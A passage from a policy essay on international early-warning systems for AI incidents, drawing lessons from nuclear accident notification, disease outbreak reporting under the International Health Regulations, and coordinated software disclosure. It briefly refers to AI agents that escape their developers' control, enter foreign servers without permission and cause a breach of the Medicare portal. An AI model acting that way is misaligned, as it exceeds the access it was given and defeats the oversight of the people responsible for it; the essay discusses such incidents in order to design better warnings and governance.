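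| Willingness to report | The sender faces the largest possible audience from the start | The first call is easy, but later ones may never follow |

The hub does better for State D on speed and reach, and the nested design protects secrets better. It is less clear which design would make governments more willing to send an alert. Some would tell one trusted partner about an accident that they would never announce to 193 governments, and a private alert is better than silence even if it goes no further. But a private alert helps State D only if the partner can stop the agent or passes the warning on.

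A hub also depends heavily on one institution. If its computers fail or a powerful member blocks its budget, nobody receives an alert. With nested rings, the inner states would still be able to alert each other.

A mixed design would send the short warning straight to the hub and share the sensitive details only with the inner circles of states that State A trusts. State A would call State B, send the short warning to the hub an hour later and give its allies the technical report, without waiting for any of the talks to finish. State D would hear after nine hours, almost as early as under a pure hub. But this still depends on State A reporting to the hub. With the invented figures, and with State A able to block both routes, the mixed design reaches State D more often than a hub alone only if the rate of direct reporting stays above about 24%.

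## Does a warning reach the outer layer in time? The record of nuclear accidents

Nuclear safety has combined bilateral, allied and universal channels since the late 1980s. Neighbouring countries have agreements to warn each other of accidents, the European Union runs a channel for its members, and an international convention provides the universal layer. This system is the closest available test for AI alerts, because governments have used it in real emergencies. In one case, they did not use it when they probably should have.

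### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. No treaty on nuclear accidents required the Soviet government to tell other countries, and it said nothing for almost three days.

| Moscow time | Event | Hours since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 01:23 | The reactor explodes | 0 |
| 27 April, 14:00 | Soviet authorities begin to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat | 37 |
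| 28 April, about 09:00 | A radiation alarm sounds at the Forsmark power station in Sweden | 56 |
| 28 April, 21:02 | Soviet television announces the accident | 68 |

Forsmark is more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, and its staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. After they ruled that out, Swedish experts used the wind direction to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked the Soviet government about it, and the short television statement followed that evening. Nobody can know how much longer the government would have waited without the Swedish measurements.

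The Soviet government clearly understood the danger by the afternoon of 27 April, when it moved nearly 50,000 people out of Pripyat. Other countries heard nothing for another 31 hours. Even Poland, a military ally, had to rely largely on its own instruments, so belonging to the alliance did not help it. Iodine protects the thyroid best when taken shortly before exposure to the radiation or within a few hours afterwards. Poland began giving it to children on 29 April, when the cloud had been over the country for more than a day.

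### What the 1986 Convention requires

Governments adopted a treaty five months later. Under the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), a state must report an accident at a listed type of facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel. The duty applies when radioactive material is escaping or likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must also report such accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction. However, the reporting government judges how much radiation would matter to another country, and a government that would rather say nothing can set that level high.

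When an accident meets this trigger, the government must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and every state that the release may physically affect. The Convention sets no deadline in hours. The first notice needs to include only the nature, time and place of the accident. A fuller report must follow "promptly", covering the cause, the amount released, the weather and any measures to protect the public. The government has to supply only the data it has at the time, then add to them later. Under a similar AI rule, OpenAI could not have justified its delay over the Medicare breach by saying it wanted to give a full account.

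The Agency must immediately forward the first notice to all parties to the Convention, all its member states, any other state that may be affected and the relevant international organisations. It gives the fuller report only to members, parties and organisations that ask for it. In the universal layer, the short notice therefore goes to all recipients in parallel, and a distant country gets it without having to ask.

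The secrecy rule is nearly the reverse of originator control. Recipients may use the fuller report without restriction unless the sender supplied it in confidence. The confidentiality clause does not mention the first notice, so a sender apparently cannot invoke it to stop the basic facts from spreading. An AI convention could likewise keep the first notice open and let senders provide the technical details in confidence.

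The list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other nuclear accidents, so reporting a warhead accident is voluntary. The five main nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would report such accidents anyway. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI, which would leave a larger gap because an army and a hospital can use the same model.

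The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has been in force since October 1986. Article 9 invites states to make bilateral and regional arrangements on the same subject, and Article 10 preserves the rights and duties in their other agreements. A government that has warned its neighbour still has to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency. A combined AI design would need the same rule, so that a bilateral or allied warning does not replace the universal one.

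The Convention is much weaker on enforcement and sets no penalty for failing to notify. A state can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but the other state may opt out of both procedures. The Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did so when they signed.

Membership also spread slowly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* shows that Albania joined in 2003, Angola in 2004 and Bahrain in 2011. Afghanistan signed on the first day, but the database lists no ratification. This matters less because the Agency must inform its own members, so a country can receive notices without joining the Convention. An AI secretariat could likewise send alerts to states that had promised nothing in return.

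### Neighbours and the European Union

Bilateral agreements are most useful to countries near another country's reactors. Austria has no working nuclear power station, but several of its neighbours do. A fact sheet from HERCA (2023), an association of European radiation protection authorities, lists both the Agency's platform and bilateral agreements as parts of Austria's alarm scheme. Such agreements can also cover events too small for the Convention. In 2000, for example, the Czech Republic agreed to tell Austria about unusual events at its Temelín power station, near their border.

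The European club channel is ECURIE, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange. Its legal basis is the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (1987), which cites Chernobyl as the reason the European Commission needs prompt information in an agreed format. According to EU Monitor, a later agreement extended ECURIE to some countries outside the Union, including candidates for membership. The two systems differ mainly in what obliges a state to report.

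| Question | 1986 Convention | ECURIE |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | A release that could affect another state's radiological safety | A decision to take widespread measures to protect the public |
| Who has to report? | The state responsible for the facility or activity | Any member that takes such measures, even if the radiation came from abroad |
| Whom does the central body inform? | All parties and Agency members, other states that may be affected, and relevant organisations | All other member states |
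| How can the sender protect secrets? | It can supply the fuller report in confidence | It can do the same, and can leave out details that would endanger national security |

ECURIE's trigger is wider because it also applies to states affected by an accident elsewhere. If Poland detected a dangerous cloud today and told people to stay indoors, it would have to inform the Commission, even if the country where the cloud began had said nothing. The Commission would then have to forward the report to every other member immediately. It must also forward any information it receives about accidents outside the Union. In the previous section's invented case, this would be a second route to the outside state, one that does not begin with State A.

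The trigger is also easier to check, because officials may argue for days over whether a release is significant, but they know whether they have ordered an evacuation. Under this rule, the evacuation of Pripyat in 1986 would have required the Soviet Union to report no later than 37 hours after the accident. The drawback is that a government that does nothing to protect its own people does not have to report.

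An AI version could require a government to alert others whenever it takes an emergency measure, such as ordering hospitals to disconnect a product. Australia would have had to send an alert if it had taken the Medicare portal offline because of the breach. Warnings under this rule would often come late, but they would not depend on the developer or its government.

ECURIE alerts can also go wrong. In June 2008 the Krško power station in Slovenia lost some coolant. Slovenia alerted its European partners the same day, although no radiation had escaped and the public needed no protection. It also sent Austria a form that described the event as an exercise, and had to correct it. The Commission publicised the alert, and for a few hours many Europeans thought a serious accident was under way. Slovenia drew criticism for an event that a more secretive government could probably have kept to itself.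 A group of countries that wants early alerts has to accept some unnecessary ones.

### One report for two systems

An EU country that has a serious nuclear accident must report it to both the European Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency. If officials had to fill in a separate form for each during the emergency, they might put one off, probably the one meant for distant countries.

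The European Commission runs a platform called WebECURIE, and the Agency runs the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The two platforms can exchange reports in a common electronic format, so an official can enter the information once. The Agency also has access to the contact details that national authorities keep on WebECURIE, according to a Commission privacy notice. Officials can also use WebECURIE for urgent events that do not meet the legal trigger, according to the Commission's *European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE)*.

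Radiation measurements are shared in a similar way. In the *Commission Decision of 15 July 2010 on the conclusion of a Memorandum* (2010), the European Commission agreed to share with the Agency its software for collecting radiation readings from across Europe. By 2018 the Agency's world radiation map was receiving the European readings every hour, according to NERIS, a European platform for nuclear emergency planning. World Nuclear News' *International radiation mapping system launched by IAEA* explains that the map helps officials who already know about an emergency decide what to do. It does not sound an alarm by itself when a reading is high.

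More than 1,400 people from over 150 member states and 19 international organisations have accounts on USIE, the IAEA's emergency communication platform, according to the agency's *20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*. The platform alerts them when someone publishes an emergency report, and countries can also use it to request help. Even this universal layer is incomplete, because perhaps 40 of the United Nations' 193 members have no registered user.

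This arrangement is the best practical evidence that an inner layer can operate without depriving the outer one of warnings. European governments can report to both their regional group and the Agency with little more effort than reporting to one. Doing the same for AI would mean agreeing on a common format before separate ones are designed for the Paris signatories, the US-China channel and any UN body.

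### Fukushima

The Convention's largest test came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Agency's emergency centre first heard of the earthquake from the Agency's own seismic safety centre, about an hour and a half after it struck, and Japan was soon in contact. Japan declared a nuclear emergency just over four hours after the earthquake and told the Agency the same day. Other governments therefore knew of the danger well before the first explosion at the plant, which came about 25 hours after the earthquake. This was a great improvement on the 68 hours of 1986.

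The reports that followed were less satisfactory. On 15 March the Agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked Japan for faster and more detailed information, and he flew to Tokyo two days later. Other governments had to judge the risk with the information available. The United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. The plant had lost power and instruments, and for several days nobody fully understood the state of the reactors, so the poor reporting does not necessarily mean that Japanese officials were hiding anything.

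The worst failure to warn neighbours came three weeks later, on 4 April, when the plant's operator began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea protested that it had received no proper warning. In a report to the Agency that June, the Japanese government conceded that it had not given neighbouring countries enough notice. Officials had time to call Seoul because the release was planned, but they were busy with a much larger emergency. They could also have argued that the contamination was too weak to trigger the Convention. A bilateral agreement with a lower threshold would have ruled out that argument.

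Member states responded in September 2011 with an action plan that called for the Agency to analyse the likely course of an accident as well as forward what the affected country reported. An AI secretariat would face the same demand, because a small government told that an agent has escaped will immediately want to know whether it is in danger. The Agency could draw on nuclear engineers and weather models, but nobody yet has a comparable way of predicting where an AI agent will go.

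Contact seems to have become routine. Just over an hour after a strong earthquake struck Japan's Ishikawa Prefecture on 1 January 2024, Japan notified the Agency through USIE about six power stations that the earthquake might have affected, according to Energy Jobline. Japan sent the message before it knew that the reactors were undamaged, which is how an early alert should work.

### Ruthenium and silence

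In late September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms inside reactors and does not occur naturally. The highest of about 400 readings came from Romania on 30 September, according to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French nuclear regulator ASN. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health. But French experts estimated that the release was large enough that a similar accident in France would have led to measures to protect people nearby, according to AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017).

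No government had given notice of the release, so the Agency had to rely on the states that detected it. In early October several of them told the Agency what they were measuring. The Agency then formally asked the European monitoring networks for their results, partly to decide whether to recommend protective measures, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. The Agency put a summary on USIE on 13 October, 13 days after the Romanian peak. Only registered officials could read it until someone leaked it, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

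The Agency concluded in the summary that it could not identify a location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release", as quoted by Safecast, a volunteer group that measures radiation. The Agency also queried 43 member states in the region, and none reported an event that could explain the ruthenium (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020, *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*).

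Scientists did better than diplomats at finding the source. The cloud contained almost no radioactive material except ruthenium, which ruled out a reactor accident and pointed to a plant that reprocesses used fuel. Wind models placed the release between the Volga and the Urals, where Russia runs a large reprocessing plant called Mayak. Hopp and colleagues compared an air filter that caught the cloud over Vienna with four filters from before and after it. The mix of stable ruthenium isotopes in the filter from the cloud matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor, which Mayak routinely reprocesses. They concluded that an accident at Mayak was the most likely cause, and that the release was probably the largest accidental one ever from civilian reprocessing.

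Russia has always denied that the ruthenium came from Mayak. Its state nuclear company reported no incidents at any of its sites, and a senior Russian nuclear scientist argued that if Mayak were the source, the soil around it would be extremely contaminated. Inspectors could have tested this by taking samples there. A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 but reached no joint conclusion on the source. ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* records that European regulators asked for measurements on site and that the request "did not receive a positive answer". The evidence that Mayak was the source is strong, but it comes from outside the plant.

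It is unclear whether anyone broke the Convention. The French regulator wrote that the state of origin should have informed the Agency, as the Convention required. The Convention covers reprocessing plants, and the cloud crossed borders, but a government could argue that the levels abroad were harmless and so had no safety significance for another state. ECURIE's trigger would not have applied either, because no member had to take widespread measures to protect its population. Both duties can therefore fail to cover an accident that is dangerous near its source but only measurable elsewhere. Alert rules that required harm abroad would leave the same gap for AI near misses.

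### What exercises can test

The Agency regularly tests its system. Its simplest exercises check that the contact points answer, and every few years it runs a full simulation of a severe accident. In June 2017, about 80 countries took part in a simulated accident at the Paks power station in Hungary. In June 2025, more than 75 countries joined a 36-hour simulation of an accident at Cernavodă in Romania.

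These are large numbers for a voluntary drill, and the practice probably helps officials respond faster in a real emergency. But such an exercise begins when the host country reports its simulated accident, so it cannot show whether a government would report a real and embarrassing one. The Paks exercise, held about three months before the ruthenium cloud, had this limit. AI exercises would have it too, unless the organisers sometimes told the host to stay silent and measured how long the others took to notice.

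### What carries over to AI

The treaty's structure would suit AI well. It combines a short first notice, a central body that must forward it, contact points available at any hour, and a clause that preserves the universal duty alongside private agreements. The nuclear record gives some reason to expect that governments would use such a system for accidents they cannot hide, as Japan could not hide Fukushima when it was on live television.

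Radiation is unusual in that other countries can measure it themselves, as Sweden did after Chernobyl without needing anyone's permission. Detection from abroad can also help when the country of origin does not know that anything is wrong. In August 2025, American authorities reported finding radioactive caesium in shipping containers from Indonesia, some of which held frozen shrimp. Indonesian investigators then discovered contamination at an industrial estate near Jakarta.

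An AI agent inside a foreign server may leave traces only in that server's logs, which other governments cannot see. Australia did not notice the Medicare breach even though it owned the logs. A stolen model may leave no trace outside the developer's systems until someone uses it. A government could therefore keep quiet about an AI incident with much less risk than the Soviet government ran in 1986.

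How far detection discourages a government from hiding an accident depends on whether others can trace the accident to its source and how heavily they penalise the silence. Suppose that a government that reports an accident suffers a loss *c* from embarrassment and claims for damages, and that one exposed after staying silent suffers *c* plus a further penalty *L*. Let *d* be the chance that someone abroad detects the accident, and *a* the chance that they can then show where it came from. Silence has the smaller expected loss whenever *d* × *a* × (*c* + *L*) is less than *c*. If *L* equals *c*, this is true only when *d* × *a* is below one half.

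For a large radioactive release over Europe, *d* is close to 1. The ruthenium case shows that this may not be enough, since Russia could dispute the source and appears to have faced only a small penalty. If *L* is zero, a state never loses more by staying silent than by reporting, however good the detectors are. With AI, *d* will often be low as well, so states would need both better detection and a real penalty for concealment. A fine on the developer for late reporting might be easier to agree on than a penalty for its government.

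Radioactivity also spreads more slowly than an AI agent can. Wind took more than a day to carry the Chernobyl cloud to Scandinavia, and radioactivity disperses and decays on the way. A notice sent after six hours would have left Sweden plenty of time. Forecasters can also predict which countries a cloud will reach, so it makes sense for the Convention to require direct notice to states that may be affected. An AI agent can reach any connected country within seconds, and whoever sends the warning may not know which countries it has reached. A notice sent after six hours could be too late for everyone, and the forwarding rule that covers all members would matter more than the duty to warn particular neighbours.

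Nuclear plants have known addresses and licences, and only a few hundred sites have power reactors. Regulators know whom to call and what counts as abnormal. But someone can copy an openly released AI model onto thousands of machines, and no list of facilities would cover them all, so the trigger for an AI alert would have to describe what a system has done, such as entering foreign servers without permission, rather than where it did it.

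Governments could still build some outside detection by placing decoy servers in many countries to record how intruding agents behave, or by asking cloud companies to share signs of unusual traffic. The Convention contains a small precedent for helping states with few resources with such monitoring. Under Article 8, a country that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state that has not joined can ask the Agency to study a radiation monitoring system for it. An AI secretariat with a similar duty could help a health ministry search its own logs without the cooperation of the country the agent came from.

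## Do states still report to everyone when reporting costs them? The record of disease outbreaks

A government that reports a disease outbreak can lose trade and tourism within days, because other countries may turn away its travellers and exports whether or not this slows the disease. Almost every government has still promised to report outbreaks, so their record shows how well governments keep such a promise when doing so is expensive.

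### From a clinic to every government

The International Health Regulations are binding rules adopted by the members of the World Health Organization (WHO). They rest on a bargain in which states tell each other about disease and, in return, limit health measures that harm trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to the first international sanitary conference in 1851.

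The bargain worked badly for a long time. By the 1970s governments had to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and they routinely neglected even that, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The current Regulations, which took effect in 2007, cover any event that could spread disease internationally. A report should travel as follows:

1. A clinic or district office notices unusual illness and tells the national health authorities.
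2. National officials assess urgent reports within 48 hours. They ask whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.
3. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country's national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. PAHO's *Risk assessment* sets out this test.
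4. WHO assesses the danger, offers help and decides what to tell other states.

Under the fourth question, the risk of being punished for an outbreak is a reason to report it. Even an official who knows little about the event can apply the test. The Medicare breach was unusual, and the same agent could have entered servers in other countries. Under a similar rule for AI, those two answers would have been enough to require a report, even before anyone had measured the harm.

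WHO can learn of an outbreak without a report from the state where it started. It may use news reports, scientists' messages and other unofficial sources, and then ask that state's government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. WHO was checking rumours in the late 1990s, and usually verified important events in less than 48 hours, according to *Rumors of disease in the global village*. Another country that finds an imported case should also tell WHO within 24 hours if it can.

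The slowest step may be the last one, passing the report on to other states. The International Atomic Energy Agency must forward a first notice immediately, but WHO generally has to keep a government's own notification from other states until one of several conditions is met. It may release the information once it declares an international emergency or confirms that the disease has crossed a border. It may also do so if control measures are unlikely to work, if the country cannot carry them out, or if other countries need to act on travel or trade at once. WHO must consult the affected government first but does not need its consent.

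This delay rewards governments for reporting by giving them some privacy at first, but it means other countries hear later. An AI secretariat could adopt the same conditions with less disadvantage to outside states, since most incidents worth an alert would already have crossed a border. But if the secretariat had to confirm the spread before telling anyone, an AI agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

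### The European alert system

The European Union's Early Warning and Response System connects its members' health authorities with the European Commission and the EU's disease control agency. Members must enter an alert when a serious health threat may affect more than one of them and may need a coordinated response. The article *Alert notifications in the EWRS* in a 2017 Commission decision required them to do so within 24 hours of first learning of the threat, without waiting for missing details.

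An earlier European Union law required a member state that notified WHO to alert the European system before or at the same time. Under the current regulation, adopted in 2022, national authorities that notify WHO "shall simultaneously notify an alert" in the European system. This rule will no longer apply if the two systems become fully interoperable, presumably because one message could then serve both.

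This is a working example of parallel release, but it protects the club's members and not outside states. A member must not tell WHO before it tells its neighbours, but the rule does not require a member that alerts its neighbours to tell WHO at the same time. The duty to tell WHO comes from the International Health Regulations, which have their own test and deadline, and WHO may then withhold the information. Spain could learn of a German outbreak on Monday and Senegal on Friday without anyone breaking a rule. An AI agreement would need the reverse rule, requiring any state that alerts its club to notify the universal secretariat at the same time.

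EU members also have to consult each other before introducing public health measures against a serious threat, unless the need is too urgent. A member that reports an outbreak therefore has some chance to object before its neighbours act, while countries outside the EU have no right to be consulted.

### SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron

The first known patient with SARS, which went on to kill 774 people, fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. China reported the outbreak to WHO 87 days later, on 11 February 2003, after rumours had already reached WHO's Beijing office. Ten days after that, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April the Chinese government raised its count of Beijing's cases from 37 to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

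China had not broken any international reporting rule, because SARS was not one of the three listed diseases. The 2005 revision of the Regulations required states to report outbreaks like this too, and gave WHO its power to use unofficial reports. COVID-19 was the hardest test of the new rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia |
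| 31 December | WHO staff find a public statement from Wuhan and an unofficial report |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the outbreak |
| 3 January | China confirms 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO informs all states |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that people are infecting each other |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

WHO found the outbreak without a notification from China and told every government within a week of the Wuhan notices. China took about two days to reply instead of one. Governments did not get confirmation that the virus spread between people until 20 January, and that delay did more damage. Some of the delay was local. Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) write in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* that slow local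 reporting set back the global response by several weeks.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's members, published its findings in May 2021. It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020 and could have told governments earlier to assume that the virus spread between people. It thought the Regulations themselves slowed WHO down. But an alert that reaches everyone can still achieve little if the recipients do not act. The Panel called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

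South Africa, by contrast, told WHO on 24 November 2021 that its scientists had identified a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. A laboratory had collected the earliest known sample 15 days earlier. WHO classed Omicron as a variant of concern on 26 November. The same day, the United Kingdom stopped flights from South Africa and several neighbours, and EU members agreed to suspend travel from the region. By 28 November, 56 countries had imposed travel measures. WHO had advised against blanket bans, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants.

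The bans also relied on a doubtful assumption about where the danger was. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. Likewise, the first country to detect an AI agent may not be where it originated or the only country affected. An alert could state where the agent was detected and leave its origin open until investigators know more.

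The travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron did not stop its scientists from reporting again. They announced two more lineages of the virus in April 2022, although most countries had stopped using travel bans by then. The government could hardly have hidden a variant for long, because many independent laboratories were also sequencing the virus and publishing the results. A government that alone held the evidence might have been less willing to report after the bans.

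### What studies of reporting times have found

Worsnop (2017) explains in *Provoking Barriers* that such a government might conceal an outbreak because other states cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once they know about it. Worsnop's later study, *Concealing Disease*, used data on reporting times from 1996 to 2014 and found evidence that states were sometimes unwilling to report.

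The best measurements of delay, which cover the same years, come from *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016), a study of 347 outbreaks. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public communication about it. After the current Regulations took effect in 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was about 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. The same daily likelihood for public communication rose by 18%, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

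One would expect this pattern if countries had become better at finding outbreaks but no more willing to announce them. But it is weak evidence about the Regulations. The improvement in discovery was greatest when Kluberg and colleagues moved the dividing line to 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. They also measured public communication, and a government may have told WHO in confidence first.

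Faster detection did not bring faster notification in Africa either. In WHO's African region, the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to four in 2019, while the median time to notify rose from one day to four, according to *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*. States may have been unwilling to report, but it is also possible that outbreaks caught early involved fewer patients and officials needed longer to decide whether they were serious.

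Ge (2022) is more optimistic about the Regulations. Before the reform, WHO could not tell others about an outbreak until a government confirmed it. Now a government that hides an outbreak risks having WHO announce it and facing the same trade restrictions. Ge finds that governments that might once have been reluctant to disclose outbreaks now do so more often. This can be consistent with Kluberg and colleagues' result, since more governments could be reporting even if the typical report does not arrive much sooner.

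Political openness may also affect how quickly outbreaks are reported. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* links reporting delays to civil liberties and human development. Kluberg and colleagues found no simple relationship between delays and democracy. The public learned of outbreaks after a median of 23 days in the most democratic quarter of cases and 32.5 days in the least democratic, but the slowest group, with a median of 47 days, had a level of democracy between the two.

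The reluctance often starts far below the national government. Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists and trainees who worked in 19 countries and territories, mostly in Asia and the Pacific. Half said a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, 43% said the same of fear of blame or punishment, 39% of pressure not to report, and 36% of fear of economic damage. One respondent described a municipality that avoided declaring a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another said officials investigated and responded first, then wrote to WHO after a week or two. The sample is small and only some training programmes passed on the invitation, so the percentages are rough. An AI agreement between governments would face the same problem if engineers or regional officials feared blame for what they reported.

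### The 2025 amendments and the American departure

WHO's members amended the Regulations in 2024, and the new text took effect on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows two changes from "may" to "should" that slightly strengthen the duty to share, though neither creates a firm obligation. A government that knows too little to complete its assessment should now keep WHO informed, and if a government refuses WHO's help, WHO should tell other states when the risk is large enough. Members rejected a proposal for an early alert below the level of an international emergency. A new committee on implementing the Regulations can advise governments but not penalise them.

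The United States had started the process in January 2022 by proposing a broad package of amendments. Under President Trump it rejected the result in July 2025 as a threat to its sovereignty. Ten other states rejected the 2024 changes. Of the eleven states, seven did so because they first needed their parliaments' approval. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text applies to 182 of 196 parties. An alert system can therefore have nearly universal membership while its members follow different versions of the rules.

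The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. The administration cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of American payments. It is less clear whether the United States is still bound by the older Regulations, which do not say what happens when a member leaves WHO. Before it left, the United States had regularly reported events to WHO. By December 2011 WHO had posted 24 American events on its secure website for member governments, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

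No single channel has replaced American access to WHO's alerts. The US administration relies on the overseas staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and on new bilateral agreements that combine health aid with sharing disease data. Kenya signed the first agreement on 4 December 2025, and a week later its High Court suspended the parts on transferring health data. California joined a WHO network of outbreak response organisations on its own, but that network is not the confidential channel between governments.

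The United States did not leave the Pan American Health Organization at the same time. It is also WHO's regional office for the Americas and handles outbreak reports there, so it offers another route to some of the same information. But Samantaroy (2026) reports in *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* that Washington has proposed to stop funding the organization.

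These arrangements may work well where the United States has staff or an agreement. Elsewhere, it has made itself something like an outside state, and American officials may have to rely on news reports or a friendly government to learn of a new virus.

### Substitution or a political break?

The order of events suggests that substitution, the drift from a universal channel to private ones, was not the main cause of the departure, although the departure resembles it. The United States announced its withdrawal almost eleven months before it signed the agreement with Kenya. Its stated complaints were about WHO itself, and it has since opposed related efforts elsewhere. *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), from the partisan World Socialist Web Site, reports that the United States blocked a UN declaration that autumn, citing "divisive ideologies" and the unfinished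 dispute over sharing pathogens and drug patents.

Private channels probably still made leaving WHO easier. A country without its own disease experts abroad would lose much more by giving up WHO's alerts. The partners could also now begin to replace reports to WHO with private ones. A health ministry that depends on American aid might tell Washington first and WHO late, or decide that it needn't tell WHO at all. Comparing the dates when Washington and WHO received reports would show whether this is happening, but no such comparison appears to be public yet.

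The United States, which hosts many of the leading AI developers, has left the World Health Organization, which runs the closest health equivalent of a universal alert system, and is seeking information from governments one by one. Whatever its reasons for leaving, it could treat an AI secretariat the same way. This strengthens the case for letting companies and the recipients of bilateral alerts notify the secretariat themselves.

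### Protecting and rewarding states that report

One remedy is to limit what other states may do to a country that reports. The Regulations already require health measures to be no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. A state that goes beyond WHO's advice and refuses travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must generally give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot force it to, and these rules did little to restrain governments that acted quickly in response to Omicron.

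If Washington reported that an American company had lost control of an agent, other governments might ban all of that company's models, or all American ones. An AI agreement could let them block the affected system at once but require written reasons and an end date for any wider restriction. But governments could not fully control the damage. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* found that decisions by the travel industry contributed significantly to the loss of travel links during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Customers and insurers might abandon an AI company in the same way.

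Such protection works much better if only reporters receive it. In the earlier comparison of reporting with silence, suppose that the loss in trade is 100, the extra penalty for concealment is 20 and the chance of exposure is 60%. Silence then costs 0.6 × 120 = 72 on average, while reporting costs 100. Protection or aid worth more than 28, given only to states that report, would make reporting cheaper.

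If other governments instead eased their restrictions for everyone, a state that hid its incident would benefit too. If the trade loss fell to *x*, reporting would cost *x* and silence would cost 0.6 × (*x* + 20), so reporting would be cheaper only when *x* was below 30. Other states would therefore have to give up more than 70% of the restrictions to make reporting cheaper than silence, while a benefit of just over 28 reserved for states that report could have the same effect. The figures are invented, but the advantage of reserving the benefit does not depend on them.

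The other main remedy is to help states that report. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of bird flu virus because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members later agreed on a system for sharing flu viruses and the benefits from them. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is meant to extend this exchange to other diseases, but governments are still arguing about the terms.

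The timing of help also matters. A World Bank insurance scheme paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in 2020, but only after deaths and international spread had passed set levels. Money on those terms may help a country recover, but it gives the country no reason to report early. An AI fund should provide both money and engineers when a credible alert arrives.

In Talwar and colleagues' survey of 56 epidemiologists, 25 thought that paying or rewarding people who report outbreaks had a high impact, and 11 thought the same of punishing those who fail to report. Many of the epidemiologists would be the people punished, which may have influenced their answers. Public credit and a promise not to dismiss whoever raised the alarm would cost little, and would suit a junior engineer at an AI company or a government laboratory.

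The independent panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice, so that concealment would be easier to expose. Member states agreed only to weaker wording, using "should". An AI secretariat with the powers the panel wanted for WHO could publish a victim's evidence while the developer's government was still deciding what to say, but it would need access to logs that companies and governments may refuse to hand over.

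Aid would do little to persuade the United States and China, the states that matter most, because they do not need engineers from a UN fund. Other governments could offer them restraint in banning their companies' products and prompt access to evidence from foreign victims, which American or Chinese investigators might need to work out what an AI agent had done. A government could get much of that evidence through private deals, though, so the offer would be stronger if victims agreed to share it first with states that had alerted everyone.

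## Can secret information become a warning for those outside? Software flaws and the AI cases of 2026

While an outbreak report can hurt the government that sends it, a report about a software flaw can hurt the people it is meant to protect, because attackers may read it before anyone fixes the flaw. Companies and security researchers have spent decades working out how to keep details of flaws within a small group and still protect everyone else. Three AI cases in 2026 raised the same problem, this time with many governments outside the group.

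### How coordinated disclosure works

Most of the software industry follows a practice called coordinated disclosure:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and privately tells the company that makes the product.
2. The company confirms the flaw. If it affects other companies' products, they join the group and agree to an embargo, a promise to say nothing before a set date.
3. Engineers write and test a fix.
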